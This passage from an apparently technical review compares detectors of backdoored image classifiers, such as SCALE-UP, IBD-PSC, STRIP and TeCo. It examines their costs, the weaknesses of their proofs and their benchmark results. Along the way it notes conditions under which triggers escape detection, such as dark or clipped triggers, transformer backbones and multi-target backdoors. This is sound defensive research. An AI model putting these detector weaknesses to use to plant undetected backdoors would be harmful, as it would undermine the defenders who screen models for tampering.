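| 15th | 100 | 27.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.1% |

Amplifying the first layer works well for BadNets, and amplifying the fifteenth works well for the other three attacks. Larger factors do not always help. In the Adaptive-Patch network, even a factor of 100,000 in the first layer moves only 0.4% of benign images, and with BATT, raising the first layer's factor from 5 to 10 cuts the share of benign images moved from 63% to 39%. A defender who does not know the attack has no way to choose the right layer and factor, so IBD-PSC applies a small factor to many layers.

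The researchers also compared their choice of the last layers with amplifying every layer at once and with starting the search from the front of the network. The table gives the AUROC for the attacks where the choice made the most difference.

| Attack | Last layers first | All layers | First layers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.678 |
| Label-consistent | 0.980 | 0.224 | 0.450 |
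| BATT | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.635 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.999 | 0.679 | 0.960 |

Both alternatives scored at least 0.91 on the remaining attacks in this comparison, and amplifying all layers raised the score for NARCISSUS from 0.939 to 0.992. The bad scores may arise because early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours. Hou and colleagues suggest that some triggers look much like benign content at that stage, so amplification disturbs both equally. The score of 0.224 means poisoned images usually lost more confidence than benign ones.

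Shrinking the parameters does not work. With factors between 0.1 and 0.9, the AUROC fell for BadNets, WaNet and BATT, and F1 approached zero. The F1 result is weak evidence by itself, because smaller features tend to lower a network's confidence on all images, so few would exceed a fixed threshold of 0.9. The drop in AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is better evidence that it matters whether the parameters are amplified or shrunk.

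The other settings seem to need little tuning. Detection improved as the amplification factor rose from 1 to 1.5, then stayed about level up to 2, the highest value tested. Using more amplified networks improved detection of WaNet and BATT up to about five networks, but the number hardly mattered for BadNets. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 could all give a high F1. The error limit in step 2 mattered only for BATT, which was detected best with a limit near 60%. For most attacks, 25 benign images were enough, but detection of SRA became stable only at 100.

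All these experiments use BadNets, WaNet and BATT, and the default settings match those that worked best on these attacks. The method's high scores on the three attacks therefore come from a slightly favorable test. This is a minor concern because the same settings also did well on the other ten attacks and on two other datasets.

### What it costs

IBD-PSC needs full access to the network, so it is useless to the defender SCALE-UP was designed for, who only rents a model.

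Running five extra networks also takes resources. Hou and colleagues put the cost as

$$M_d\,T_d=n\,M_s\,T_s,$$

where $M_s$ and $T_s$ are the memory and time for ordinary prediction, and $M_d$ and $T_d$ are those for the defence. With $n=5$, the defender can load all the copies and use five times the memory, or load one after another and take five times as long. The original network has to run too, to supply the label, so the factor is really closer to six.

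The defender can store only the original network and make the copies when needed, so disk space is not an obstacle. The copies differ from the original only in $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which account for about 9,600 of the roughly 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18. All the copies also perform the same computation up to the first amplified layer, so an implementation could do that part once per image.

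*To AC*, the published replies to the paper's reviewers, lists the time each method took per prediction on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.005 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.017 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.021 |
| STRIP | 0.065 |
| TeCo | 0.560 |

In their replies, the researchers call the extra time for IBD-PSC negligible, though it more than triples the total. They ran the amplified networks in parallel on separate machines, while SCALE-UP processed its copies of the image as one batch in a single network. IBD-PSC's small speed advantage over SCALE-UP therefore required several times the hardware. SCALE-UP also looks much slower here than in the original measurements by Guo and colleagues, who found a delay of about 5%.

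### Networks without batch normalisation

One reviewer asked the researchers to state that the defence requires batch normalisation. The reply in *To AC* lists four other limitations but not this one. The published paper also omits it, and describes batch normalisation layers as common to almost all advanced networks. That description fits convolutional networks better than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls transformers the predominant backbone for learning from images.

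Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. *IBNorm* (2025), a comparison of normalisation methods, uses layer normalisation as the standard for two vision transformers because batch normalisation does much worse on them. It uses batch normalisation for ResNet-18 because layer normalisation does worse there.

Layer normalisation also has a $\gamma$ and a $\beta$ that a defender could multiply by 1.5. But it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current image, which removes any overall change of scale. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after normalisation, and so do 3, 6 and 9. An increase in one layer would therefore not build up from layer to layer as it does in a ResNet. Amplification would still change how much each layer contributes relative to the others, which might or might not separate poisoned images from benign ones.

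Recent detectors use other methods. *PSBD*, by Li and colleagues, disturbs the network by switching on and off dropout, which randomly silences some of its neurons. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) hides more and more patches of the image and tracks how the network's internal description of it changes. Huang and colleagues examine the transformer's attention heads, the parallel units that control which patches the network draws information from. A visible patch trigger tends to make all the heads focus on the same place, while a faint overlay makes some heads focus much more narrowly than others. Their detector flags either pattern. Against BadCLIP, an attack on a model that links images with text, it caught every poisoned image and flagged 0.17% of benign ones.

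Huang's group also ran SCALE-UP, which works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's predicted labels. Its AUROC was 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 on three attacks against transformers, and it flagged between 31% and 65% of benign images. The group did not include IBD-PSC in the comparison.

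## The mathematical arguments and what they leave unexplained

Guo et al. and Hou et al. each support their detector with a theorem about a simplified network. Guo et al. argue that a poisoned image is still classified as the target class after amplification, but they prove nothing about benign images, which must change class for the test to work. Hou et al. argue that strong enough amplification causes every image to be classified as the target class, but some of their own measurements contradict this.

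### SCALE-UP's theorem

Guo and colleagues replace the network with kernel regression, which labels a new image by comparing it with every training image. A training image gets a large weight if it closely resembles the new image and a tiny weight if it does not. For an image $z$, the probability of the target class is the share of the total weight held by training images with that label:

$$\phi_t(z)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y_t}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{j}K(z,x'_j)}{\sum_{i}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{j}K(z,x'_j)},\qquad K(z,x)=e^{-2\gamma\|z-x\|^2}.$$

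Here $x_i$ are the benign training images, $x'_j$ are the poisoned ones, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

This set-up comes from *AEVA*, a detector for whole networks by Guo, Li and Liu (2021). They justified the set-up with research showing that an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method, but cautioned that their result does not directly address deep networks. The formula is also simpler than that research supports, because it takes a plain weighted average of the training labels, whereas fitting a kernel method also accounts for how similar the training images are to one another.

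The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that there are as many poisoned training images as benign ones, and pair each poisoned image with the benign image it came from.
2. Ignore the weight of benign images that belong to the target class, which can only make it harder for that class to win.
3. Show that the amplified poisoned image $n\cdot x'$ is closer to the poisoned image in each pair than to the benign one.
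4. Conclude that the poisoned images hold more than half of the weight, so the target class wins.

The two images in a pair differ only where the trigger is, so step 3 depends only on the trigger's pixels. For a trigger pixel of value $t$ and a background pixel of value $x$, the difference between the squared distances is

$$D=(nt-x)^2-(nt-t)^2=\delta^2+2(n-1)\,\delta t,\qquad \delta=t-x.$$

If $D$ is positive, the amplified trigger pixel is closer to the trigger the network saw in training than to the background. The term $\delta^2$ is never negative, but $\delta t$ is negative when the trigger pixel is darker than the background. Guo and colleagues assume that $\delta t$ averages roughly zero, which leaves only $\delta^2$.

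### Checking the step that assumes an average of zero

The paper does not test this assumption, but simple arithmetic can. The table follows a trigger pixel of 0.2 on a background of 0.8.

| Multiplier | Amplified trigger | Distance to original trigger | Distance to background | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
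| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.60 |

From a multiplier of 3 upwards, the amplified trigger pixel looks more like the clean background than like the trigger. Factoring the formula shows when this happens:

$$D=(t-x)\big((2n-1)t-x\big).$$

A trigger pixel brighter than its background always gives a positive $D$. A darker one gives a positive $D$ only if the background is more than $2n-1$ times as bright as the trigger pixel (5 times at a multiplier of 3, 21 times at a multiplier of 11). Pure white and pure black trigger pixels never give a negative value. This agrees loosely with the CIFAR-10 results of Pal and colleagues, whose plain pixel test caught far more images with a black-and-white square than with a coloured patch.

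The assumption can be wrong in a way that helps the proof, as it does when the average of $\delta t$ is positive. For example, if the random pixel values in Guo and colleagues' first trigger are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the background averages 0.5, the average of $\delta t$ is $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$.

However, even an average of exactly zero would not be enough, because $D$ appears inside an exponential. Take a trigger pixel of 0.5 and two training backgrounds, 0.2 and 0.8. The values of $\delta t$ are 0.15 and −0.15, so they cancel. At a multiplier of 3, the trigger pixel becomes 1.5, since the proof allows values above white. With $\gamma=1$, the weights from this pixel are

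$$\text{poisoned: } 2e^{-2(1.0)^2}\approx 0.27,\qquad \text{benign: } e^{-2(1.3)^2}+e^{-2(0.7)^2}\approx 0.41.$$

The benign images now have more weight, even though the assumption holds exactly. Being close adds more weight to the background of 0.8 than being far away takes from the background of 0.2. For this pixel, the same thing happens whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.25.

### How the theorem's other premises compare with the experiments

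The proof requires half of the training images to be poisoned, while Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% in their experiments. At 10%, benign images outnumber poisoned ones nine to one, so poisoned images would need nine times the weight of benign ones, on average, to make up half of the total weight. The target class could still win with less than half, because the other classes split the rest, but the proof doesn't include that argument. Guo and colleagues write that the result also applies when a network overfits its poisoned images, but the proof doesn't use overfitting.

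The proof also ignores clipping, which changes the size of $D$ but never its sign for a single pixel, and can reverse the result for several pixels together. Suppose a trigger has one white pixel and one dark pixel with a value of 0.2, on a grey background with a value of 0.5, and the multiplier is 5.

| | Amplified trigger | Squared distance to original trigger | Squared distance to background |
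|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 5, 1 | 16.64 | 20.50 |
| With clipping | 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Without clipping, the white pixel's enormous value makes the patch closer to the trigger than to plain grey. With clipping, both pixels become white, and a plain white patch is closer to plain grey than to the trigger's pattern of white and dark. Pal and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real images whose patterned trigger had turned into a blank square.

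The proof does not cover every attack. It treats the trigger's pixels separately from the rest of the image, which works for a patch but not for Blend, where every pixel mixes the trigger with the original image. WaNet's warp and BATT's rotation do not have the form the proof assumes. The theorem is meant to explain an experiment with two attacks, BadNets and ISSBA, but it covers only BadNets because ISSBA uses a different pattern for each image.

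The largest gap is that the theorem does not cover benign images. If every benign image also kept its label as its pixels were amplified, the test could not tell benign images from backdoored ones, even if the theorem were true.

The same kernel formula can also be applied to benign images in a simple case. Suppose the trigger is white and every benign image has pixels of value 0.5 where the trigger would go. Multiplying a benign image by 3 and clipping it turns those pixels white, like the trigger. If the training set has equal numbers of poisoned and benign images, the formula then predicts the target class. A benign image of a ship therefore changes its label, as the test requires, but a benign image of the target class keeps its label and is falsely flagged. This matches the very high false positive rates that Hou and colleagues measured for SCALE-UP on the target class.

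### IBD-PSC's theorem

Hou and colleagues start from a network's internal features. They assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster, dense at the centre and thinner further out, and that the network chooses the class whose cluster best accounts for an image. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A trigger must move an image into the target class wherever the image's features were before.
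2. This is possible only if the target class has the widest cluster. If another class had a wider one, points far enough out would belong to that class even with the trigger.
3. Amplifying the parameters of a batch normalisation layer makes the features larger and so pushes them away from all the clusters.
4. Points far enough out belong to the widest cluster, so the network assigns them to the target class.

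An example with one feature illustrates the last step. Suppose the "ship" cluster is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. A benign ship image has a feature value of −1, which is about nine times as likely under "ship" as under the target class. Multiplying the feature by 5 moves it to −5, further from the centre of the target class. Yet −5 is about 45 times as likely under the target class as under "ship", because the wider cluster's density falls more slowly with distance from its centre.

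This theorem does cover benign images. Poisoned images are already classified as the target class and stay there, while benign images from other classes move into it once the amplification is large enough. But the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. It concerns amplifying one layer by an arbitrarily large factor, while the detector multiplies ten or more layers by 1.5, and the proof doesn't connect the two. The theorem also concerns the predicted label, whereas the detector measures confidence.

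Step 2 is the weakest part. Hou and colleagues need the trigger to work at every point in feature space, or at least most points, but real images occupy only a limited region. Suppose the "ship" cluster is centred at 0 and the target class at 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger adds 10 to the feature. The backdoor works almost perfectly without either cluster becoming wider. Multiplying a benign ship's value of −1 by 5 gives −5, which is still in "ship", so the test would miss this backdoor.

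The proof rules out such a large shift by assuming that the trigger is tiny. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Hou and colleagues assume that the length of the trigger's change to the image, $\sqrt{\sum(\text{change})^2}$, is much less than 1. They then estimate the change in the features with a straight-line approximation. Their own BadNets trigger covers 3×3 pixels with three colour values each. If it changes each of these 27 values by 0.5, the length is $\sqrt{27\times 0.25}\approx 2.6$. BATT's trigger is a rotation, which changes most of the picture.

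*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which studies what remains after a defender removes a known trigger, instead describes a backdoor as a large shift in feature space. A poisoned network learns a shortcut that moves images with the trigger into the target class's region. Other changes to an image can produce the same shift, so patterns other than the original trigger can activate the backdoor. This could explain why an amplified trigger often still works, even if the target class's cluster is not unusually wide.

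### The theorem compared with the measurements

If the theorem held for real networks, amplifying any one layer by a large enough factor would make the network assign every benign image to the target class. The table shows the share of benign CIFAR-10 images assigned to that class at a factor of 100,000, the largest that Hou and colleagues tried.

| Layer amplified | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adaptive-Patch |
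|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 5th | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 15th | 29.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Eight of the twelve results match the theorem and two come close, which is more than chance would explain, since each class contains a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. The other two contradict it. A larger factor is unlikely to help, because for BadNets at the fifteenth layer, raising the factor from 1,000 to 100,000 increased the share only from 28.9% to 29.0%.

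The way a ResNet computes its output suggests why the share levels off. Once one layer's output is very large, the fixed constants in the later layers hardly matter, so doubling that output roughly doubles all the class scores and keeps them in the same order. The label then depends on the proportions among the features, not their size, and different images can settle on different labels. A network that chose the class with the best-fitting Gaussian cluster would not behave this way.

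The theorem also does not explain why IBD-PSC raises fewer false alarms than expected on genuine images of the target class. The theorem implies that amplification should keep these images in the target class, so IBD-PSC should wrongly flag most of them. It does so with WaNet, but it flags fewer than 1% with BadNets and BATT, even though amplifying the fifteenth layer alone can make the BATT network assign every benign image to the target class. In most of the backdoored networks, amplification lowers confidence for genuine target-class images.

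The theorem also does not clearly separate backdoored networks from clean ones. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that the clusters of a well-trained network have nearly equal widths. But unless the widths are exactly equal, one cluster is the widest, and under the same Gaussian assumption distant points would belong to that class. Genuine images of that class would then look poisoned even in a network without a backdoor.

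### What later theory adds

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse how networks learn backdoors, though neither studies an amplification test. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training images but kept it fixed at test time. They trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the images poisoned by a 2×2-pixel trigger in a corner. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell. They also prove a similar result for simpler models. When the training trigger is very strong, the model needs only a slight response to it to classify the poisoned images, and that response is too weak for the fixed trigger to work at test time.

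This is consistent with the experiment that inspired SCALE-UP, in which Li, Zhai and colleagues brightened the trigger after training. The effect of brightening depends on whether it happens before or after training, so a brighter trigger does not always help the attacker.

The models in these proofs are linear. Each computes a weighted sum of an image's values, with no added constant, and chooses the class by whether the sum is positive. Multiplying the image by 5 multiplies the sum by 5 and never changes its sign, so without clipping, every image would keep its label, whether poisoned or benign. An explanation of why benign images behave differently under SCALE-UP must therefore involve clipping, added constants or the network's nonlinearity.

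Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model with one nonlinear part:

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+c.$$

The term $u^{\top}x$ measures how strongly the input matches a learned direction $u$. The coefficient $\beta$ is zero without poisoning and negative with it. If $u$ also points towards the trigger, the squared term detects the trigger and pushes matching inputs towards the target class. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes.

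A model that cannot learn such a direction needs a much stronger trigger when poisoned samples are rare. If the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 100, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while a model with the squared term needs one about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik also apply the linear result to kernel methods, because these do not learn new features during training. They conclude that estimates from such models understate how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. This gives reason to doubt that kernel regression, the basis of SCALE-UP's theorem, represents a backdoored network well.

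The squared term could also explain both halves of the amplification test, although the paper does not make this connection. Suppose the score is $0.7-0.04t^2$, where 0.7 comes from the ship, $t$ measures how closely the picture matches the trigger, and a negative score means the target class. A benign picture of a ship has $t=1$ and a poisoned one has $t=5$. Multiplying the pixel values by $n$ multiplies the first term by $n$ and the second by $n^2$.

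| Multiplier | Benign ship | Poisoned ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −21.5 |
| 20 | −2 | −386 |

The poisoned ship moves further into the target class, and the benign one eventually follows. The example has only two classes and ignores clipping. Seddik and Seddik assume Gaussian data in their proofs, and they ran most of their tests on random data with the same averages and variances as real image sets. In a separate experiment with a neural network, learning new features again reduced the trigger strength the attack needed.

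### Trigger overfitting as an explanation

Guo and colleagues attribute the classifier's stable confidence on poisoned images to overfitting, but the word is misleading. Overfitting usually means that a network has learned its training examples too exactly and does worse on new ones. A network that had overfitted the trigger in that way would stop recognising it once amplification changed its colours. The test works only if the network responds to the trigger so strongly and broadly that altered versions still work. In an experiment with several triggers for one target class, Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that the network has "generalized" to the triggers.

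Their evidence that overfitting is necessary is also mixed. They list it as a requirement of SCALE-UP, but also report a BadNets test on CIFAR-10 with only 0.4% of the training images poisoned. The attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, and they describe such networks as not overfitting the trigger. SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on the poisoned images that fooled the network, and above 0.8 on all poisoned images. This may be because the network responds strongly to the trigger in some images and hardly at all in others. The test would then need a strong response only in the images where the attack succeeds.

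Hou and colleagues plotted the features of benign and poisoned images before and after amplifying either the pixels or the model's parameters. Benign images moved further than poisoned ones in both cases, and the difference was larger when they amplified parameters. This is consistent with the model responding strongly to the trigger, but the plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve distances.

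*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) gives more direct support because it varies the attack. It tests backdoors that send images to one or more target classes, depending on what the images show. When the researchers amplified batch normalisation layers, poisoned images kept their labels only if there was a single target class. With more target classes, the network has to recognise the object as well as the trigger, so the trigger alone cannot determine the label. The researchers conclude that the network overfits the trigger less, but they infer this from the same label changes that the reduced overfitting is meant to explain.

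A strong response to a trigger does not always make a model's output stable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, studied text-to-image models by multiplying the scores that control how much each word influences each part of the picture. Prompts with a trigger usually caused larger and less regular changes inside the model than benign prompts did, and the direction of the difference varied between attacks. Their detector therefore learns how the model normally responds to benign prompts and flags any large departure from that.

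## Comparisons with plain confidence and with other disturbances

A poisoned image may keep its label under amplification only because the network was already very confident in it. If so, a defender who can see the network's confidences could skip the amplified copies and flag every image with unusually high confidence. A defender could also disturb the image in other ways instead of amplifying it, such as blurring it or overlaying a second picture.

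### What confidence alone reveals

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor planted with few poisoned images works only if the network becomes very confident about those images. They gradually raised the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack. When the attack succeeded 85% of the time, confidence averaged 0.95 for poisoned training images and 0.92 for benign ones in the target class. They then tried six attacks at poisoning rates just high enough for 95% success. In each case, most poisoned images received higher confidence than the benign ones.

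A gap of 0.03 between averages is little for a screen to work with. Suppose a defender flags every image with a confidence above 0.9, the threshold that IBD-PSC applies after amplification. If a share $s$ of the benign images lies above 0.9, their average confidence can be at most

$$s\times 1+(1-s)\times 0.9=0.9+0.1s.$$

An average of 0.92 therefore requires $s$ to be at least 0.2. The rule would flag at least a fifth of the benign images in the target class, and probably many more.

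The paper also offers a theorem that limits how much worse a backdoored network can do than a clean one on ordinary data. The theorem gives the idea little support, because it treats a larger drop in performance as a sign of a more successful attack, whereas a well-made backdoor hardly affects performance on ordinary data.

The resulting detector, DTInspector, uses confidence only to sort images, and it judges a whole network instead of single inputs. The defender needs both the network and its training set, and does the following for each class:

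1. Sort the training images that the network assigns to the class by confidence, and take the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.
2. Learn a small patch that moves about 95% of the high-confidence images to some other class.
3. Put the same patch on the low-confidence images and compute the share that change class, called the transfer ratio.
4. Compare the ratios across classes, and treat the network as backdoored if one class has an unusually low ratio.

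In the target class, the high-confidence images are mostly poisoned, so the easiest patch is one that covers the trigger. This patch has little effect on the low-confidence images, which have no trigger. In any other class, the patch has to disrupt the network's recognition of real objects, so it changes the low-confidence images too.

DTInspector was correct for 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. It failed on a face dataset when the trigger was a reflection over the middle of the face, because a patch there also disrupts benign images. An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Yao and colleagues' *Confidence Matters* (2022), reports how few poisoned images the method needs. On CIFAR-10 it detected a BadNets backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.07% (35 images), when the attack succeeded 72% of the time, but missed one at 0.06% (30 images), when the attack succeeded 66% of the time. Both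 counts are too small to fill the high-confidence group of 50, so the limit may come from the size of the group as much as from the network's confidence.

Wang and colleagues also tried leaving out the patch and comparing the network's features for the two groups directly. This simpler test wrongly flagged the clean networks for two of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it gave the clean network a higher anomaly score (6.95) than a backdoored one (5.54). Sorting by confidence was useful only when a second step disturbed the images. Because the comparison measured differences in features, it does not show how well confidence would work as a score for single images.

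### Overlaying other pictures

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) disturb an input by blending it with other images. They expect a normal network's prediction for a benign image to vary with the overlay, because the prediction should depend on the whole input. If the prediction stays the same whatever the overlay, something in the input is probably forcing it.

The defender blends the input with several benign images, one at a time, and measures how uncertain the network is about each blend. The measure is entropy:

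$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Suppose a blend containing a trigger gets probabilities of 0.98 for "lorry" and 0.02 for "ship". Its entropy is about 0.14. A blend of two benign pictures with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of about 1.57. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the input if the average is low.

STRIP and SCALE-UP both flag images whose predictions are too stable, but they depend on different properties of the trigger. For STRIP to work, the trigger must still determine the label when another image is overlaid, which a high-contrast patch can do more easily than a faint pattern. SCALE-UP works only if the trigger remains effective after its pixels are brightened and clipped.

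### Corruptions of rising severity

TeCo, described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), tests whether a classifier's prediction for an image is equally stable under different kinds of corruption. It applies each kind at rising severity and records how severe it must be before the predicted label changes. In a backdoored network, predictions for benign images tend to withstand different corruptions about equally well, while predictions for triggered images tend to withstand some much better than others. The method needs only predicted labels and no benign images.

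The severities in this table are invented. Each number is the level at which the label first changes.

| Image | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Compression | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign ship | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Poisoned frog | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.06 |

The two images are about equally stable on average, so a test of overall stability would miss the frog. TeCo would flag the frog because its results vary so much from one disturbance to another. A detector that only brightened the images would also flag the frog, but one that only added noise would score it as less suspicious than the ship.

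TeCo assumes that no trigger withstands every corruption equally well or breaks equally early under all of them, although the paper says it makes no assumptions about the type of trigger. The researchers speculate that triggers respond unevenly because the network has learned two tasks, recognising objects and recognising the trigger, which corruptions affect differently. They base this on plots of the features and on adaptive attacks.

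### Results on shared benchmarks

Three groups tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 as a rival to their own detectors. Their AUROCs differ widely.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.884 | – |
| TUAP | 0.671 | – | 0.986 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | – |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.896 |
| Blend | – | 0.453 | 0.996 |

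Published results conflict on whether overlaying or amplification works better. SCALE-UP beats STRIP on all seven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 results of Hou and colleagues, but STRIP beats SCALE-UP on seven of the eight attacks that Pal and colleagues ran. On Blend, STRIP is almost perfect in one paper and slightly worse than chance in another. Pal and colleagues scored images that the network had trained on, which may have made the poisoned predictions harder to disturb with an overlay, but neither group tested this explanation.

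In the CIFAR-10 tests by Pal and colleagues, STRIP outperformed MSPC most on DFST (0.768 against 0.575) and TUAP (0.986 against 0.928). On the ImageNet subset, MSPC was far better than STRIP at detecting BadNets images (0.998 against 0.868).

AUROC also doesn't show how few false alarms STRIP can raise. Wang and colleagues ran STRIP on a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 250 of them poisoned. It flagged 160 of the poisoned images (64%) and 65 of the benign ones (0.13%). They present this as a weakness because 65 of the 225 flagged images were benign. But if MSPC kept the rates it had against BadNets at 10% poisoning, it would catch all 250 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 7,800 benign ones. A defender who wants to keep the benign data might well prefer STRIP.

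In Hou and colleagues' tests of thirteen CIFAR-10 attacks, TeCo had the higher AUROC on eight and SCALE-UP on five. TeCo did much better against TaCT, SRA, NARCISSUS and WaNet, while SCALE-UP did much better against PhysicalBA and the label-consistent attack. On the ImageNet subset, TeCo scored above 0.9 on every attack except BATT, where it scored 0.690 and SCALE-UP scored 0.967. A defender who ran both would catch more attacks but would also get the false alarms of both.

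### Replacing amplification with noise

Guo and colleagues tested whether SCALE-UP would work with another kind of disturbance by replacing the amplified copies with copies containing increasing amounts of random noise. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC with noise was reportedly 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA, compared with 0.918 and 0.945 with amplification.

If that is right, the test depends on choosing a disturbance that harms the trigger less than the rest of the image. ISSBA fits this explanation well, because amplification strengthens its faint pattern along with everything else, whereas random noise can obscure it. The WaNet result is weaker evidence, because later groups could not reproduce SCALE-UP's high score on that attack.

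The experiment combined noise with label counting, but noise might work better if the defender can see the classifier's confidence. *An Adaptive Black-Box Defense Against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* proposes a detector that adds random noise to the input many times and tracks how the confidence changes.

### Replacing confidence with labels

Hou and colleagues, conversely, kept IBD-PSC's amplified networks but counted matching labels instead of averaging confidences. With BadNets, this raised the false positive rate on benign images outside the target class from 1.9% to 9.8%. The next table combines the target class with the others, assuming all ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common.

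| Attack | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC with labels | IBD-PSC with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.4% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| PhysicalBA | 30.6% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| ISSBA | 28.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 32.6% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Blend | 23.2% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| BATT | 22.7% | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| SRA | 33.0% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| WaNet | 33.0% | 17.2% | 14.3% |

Using confidence instead of labels reduces IBD-PSC's false alarms about fivefold for BadNets and hardly at all for SRA. Even the version that uses labels raises far fewer false alarms than SCALE-UP, so most of IBD-PSC's advantage in this table comes from something else, which could be the amplified parameters, the benign images used to choose the layers, or a stricter threshold.

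The false positive rate was also bound to fall or stay the same if both versions used IBD-PSC's usual threshold of 0.9. Five confidences that average more than 0.9 add up to more than 4.5, and none can exceed 1, so each must be above 0.5. The original label is then the top choice in all five networks, so the label version flags every image that the confidence version flags, and sometimes more. For the same reason, switching to confidence cannot raise the true positive rate. The comparison reports only false positives, so it does not show how many poisoned images the switch lets through.

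### When a disturbance adds to confidence

Kalita and Singh (2026) study a more general version of the question in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They ask whether a prediction's stability under small changes to the image helps reveal mistakes when the defender already knows the network's original output.

Their argument uses the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The margin $\gamma$ is the gap between the two highest scores, and the displacement $\Delta$ is the change in all the scores when someone disturbs the image. They prove that the label can change only if

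$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

Whether a disturbance changes an image's label depends partly on the margin between the top two scores, which the defender could calculate without disturbing the image. Suppose an image scores 6 for "ship" and 2 for "aeroplane", a margin of 4. If blurring lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1.5, "ship" still leads by 1.5. The same changes in score would change the label of an image with a margin of 2.

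Stability can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh state the condition under which it adds nothing:

$$(\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_K)\perp Z\mid z.$$

Here $z$ stands for the original scores, $Z$ indicates whether the prediction is correct, and $K$ is the number of disturbances. In words, correct and incorrect predictions with the same original scores respond to the disturbances in the same way.

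Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. In convolutional networks that reused features learned on ImageNet, a score based on stability did worse than plain confidence by 0.057 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Stability did help when the network's confidence was misleading. The researchers altered images slightly to cause confident mistakes, changing no pixel by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. The stability score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. It also helped on images with added noise. But a detector that combined stability with confidence improved almost not at all on noisy images unless it had already trained on labelled examples of noise, and a backdoor defender has no labelled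 examples of the trigger.

The paper studies wrong predictions rather than triggers, but its proof applies to any yes-or-no property of an image. If $Z$ indicates whether the image is poisoned, amplification adds information only when poisoned and benign images with the same original scores respond to it differently. Backdoors look like a case where amplification would help, because a trigger also makes a network confidently wrong.

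The altered images in that experiment were less stable than clean ones, whereas SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC look for images that are more stable. A benign image with a large margin is also very stable. If poisoned images have larger margins, as the results from Wang and colleagues suggest, a test that counts unchanged labels may partly be measuring the original confidence, using more computation than necessary.

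The strength of the disturbance makes this less likely. Kalita and Singh used mild disturbances, such as making an image 10% brighter, and stronger ones made their score worse at finding mistakes. SCALE-UP multiplies pixel values by up to 11, and IBD-PSC amplifies layers until the network misclassifies most benign images. At that strength, even benign images with large margins can change label, so the original margin should matter less.

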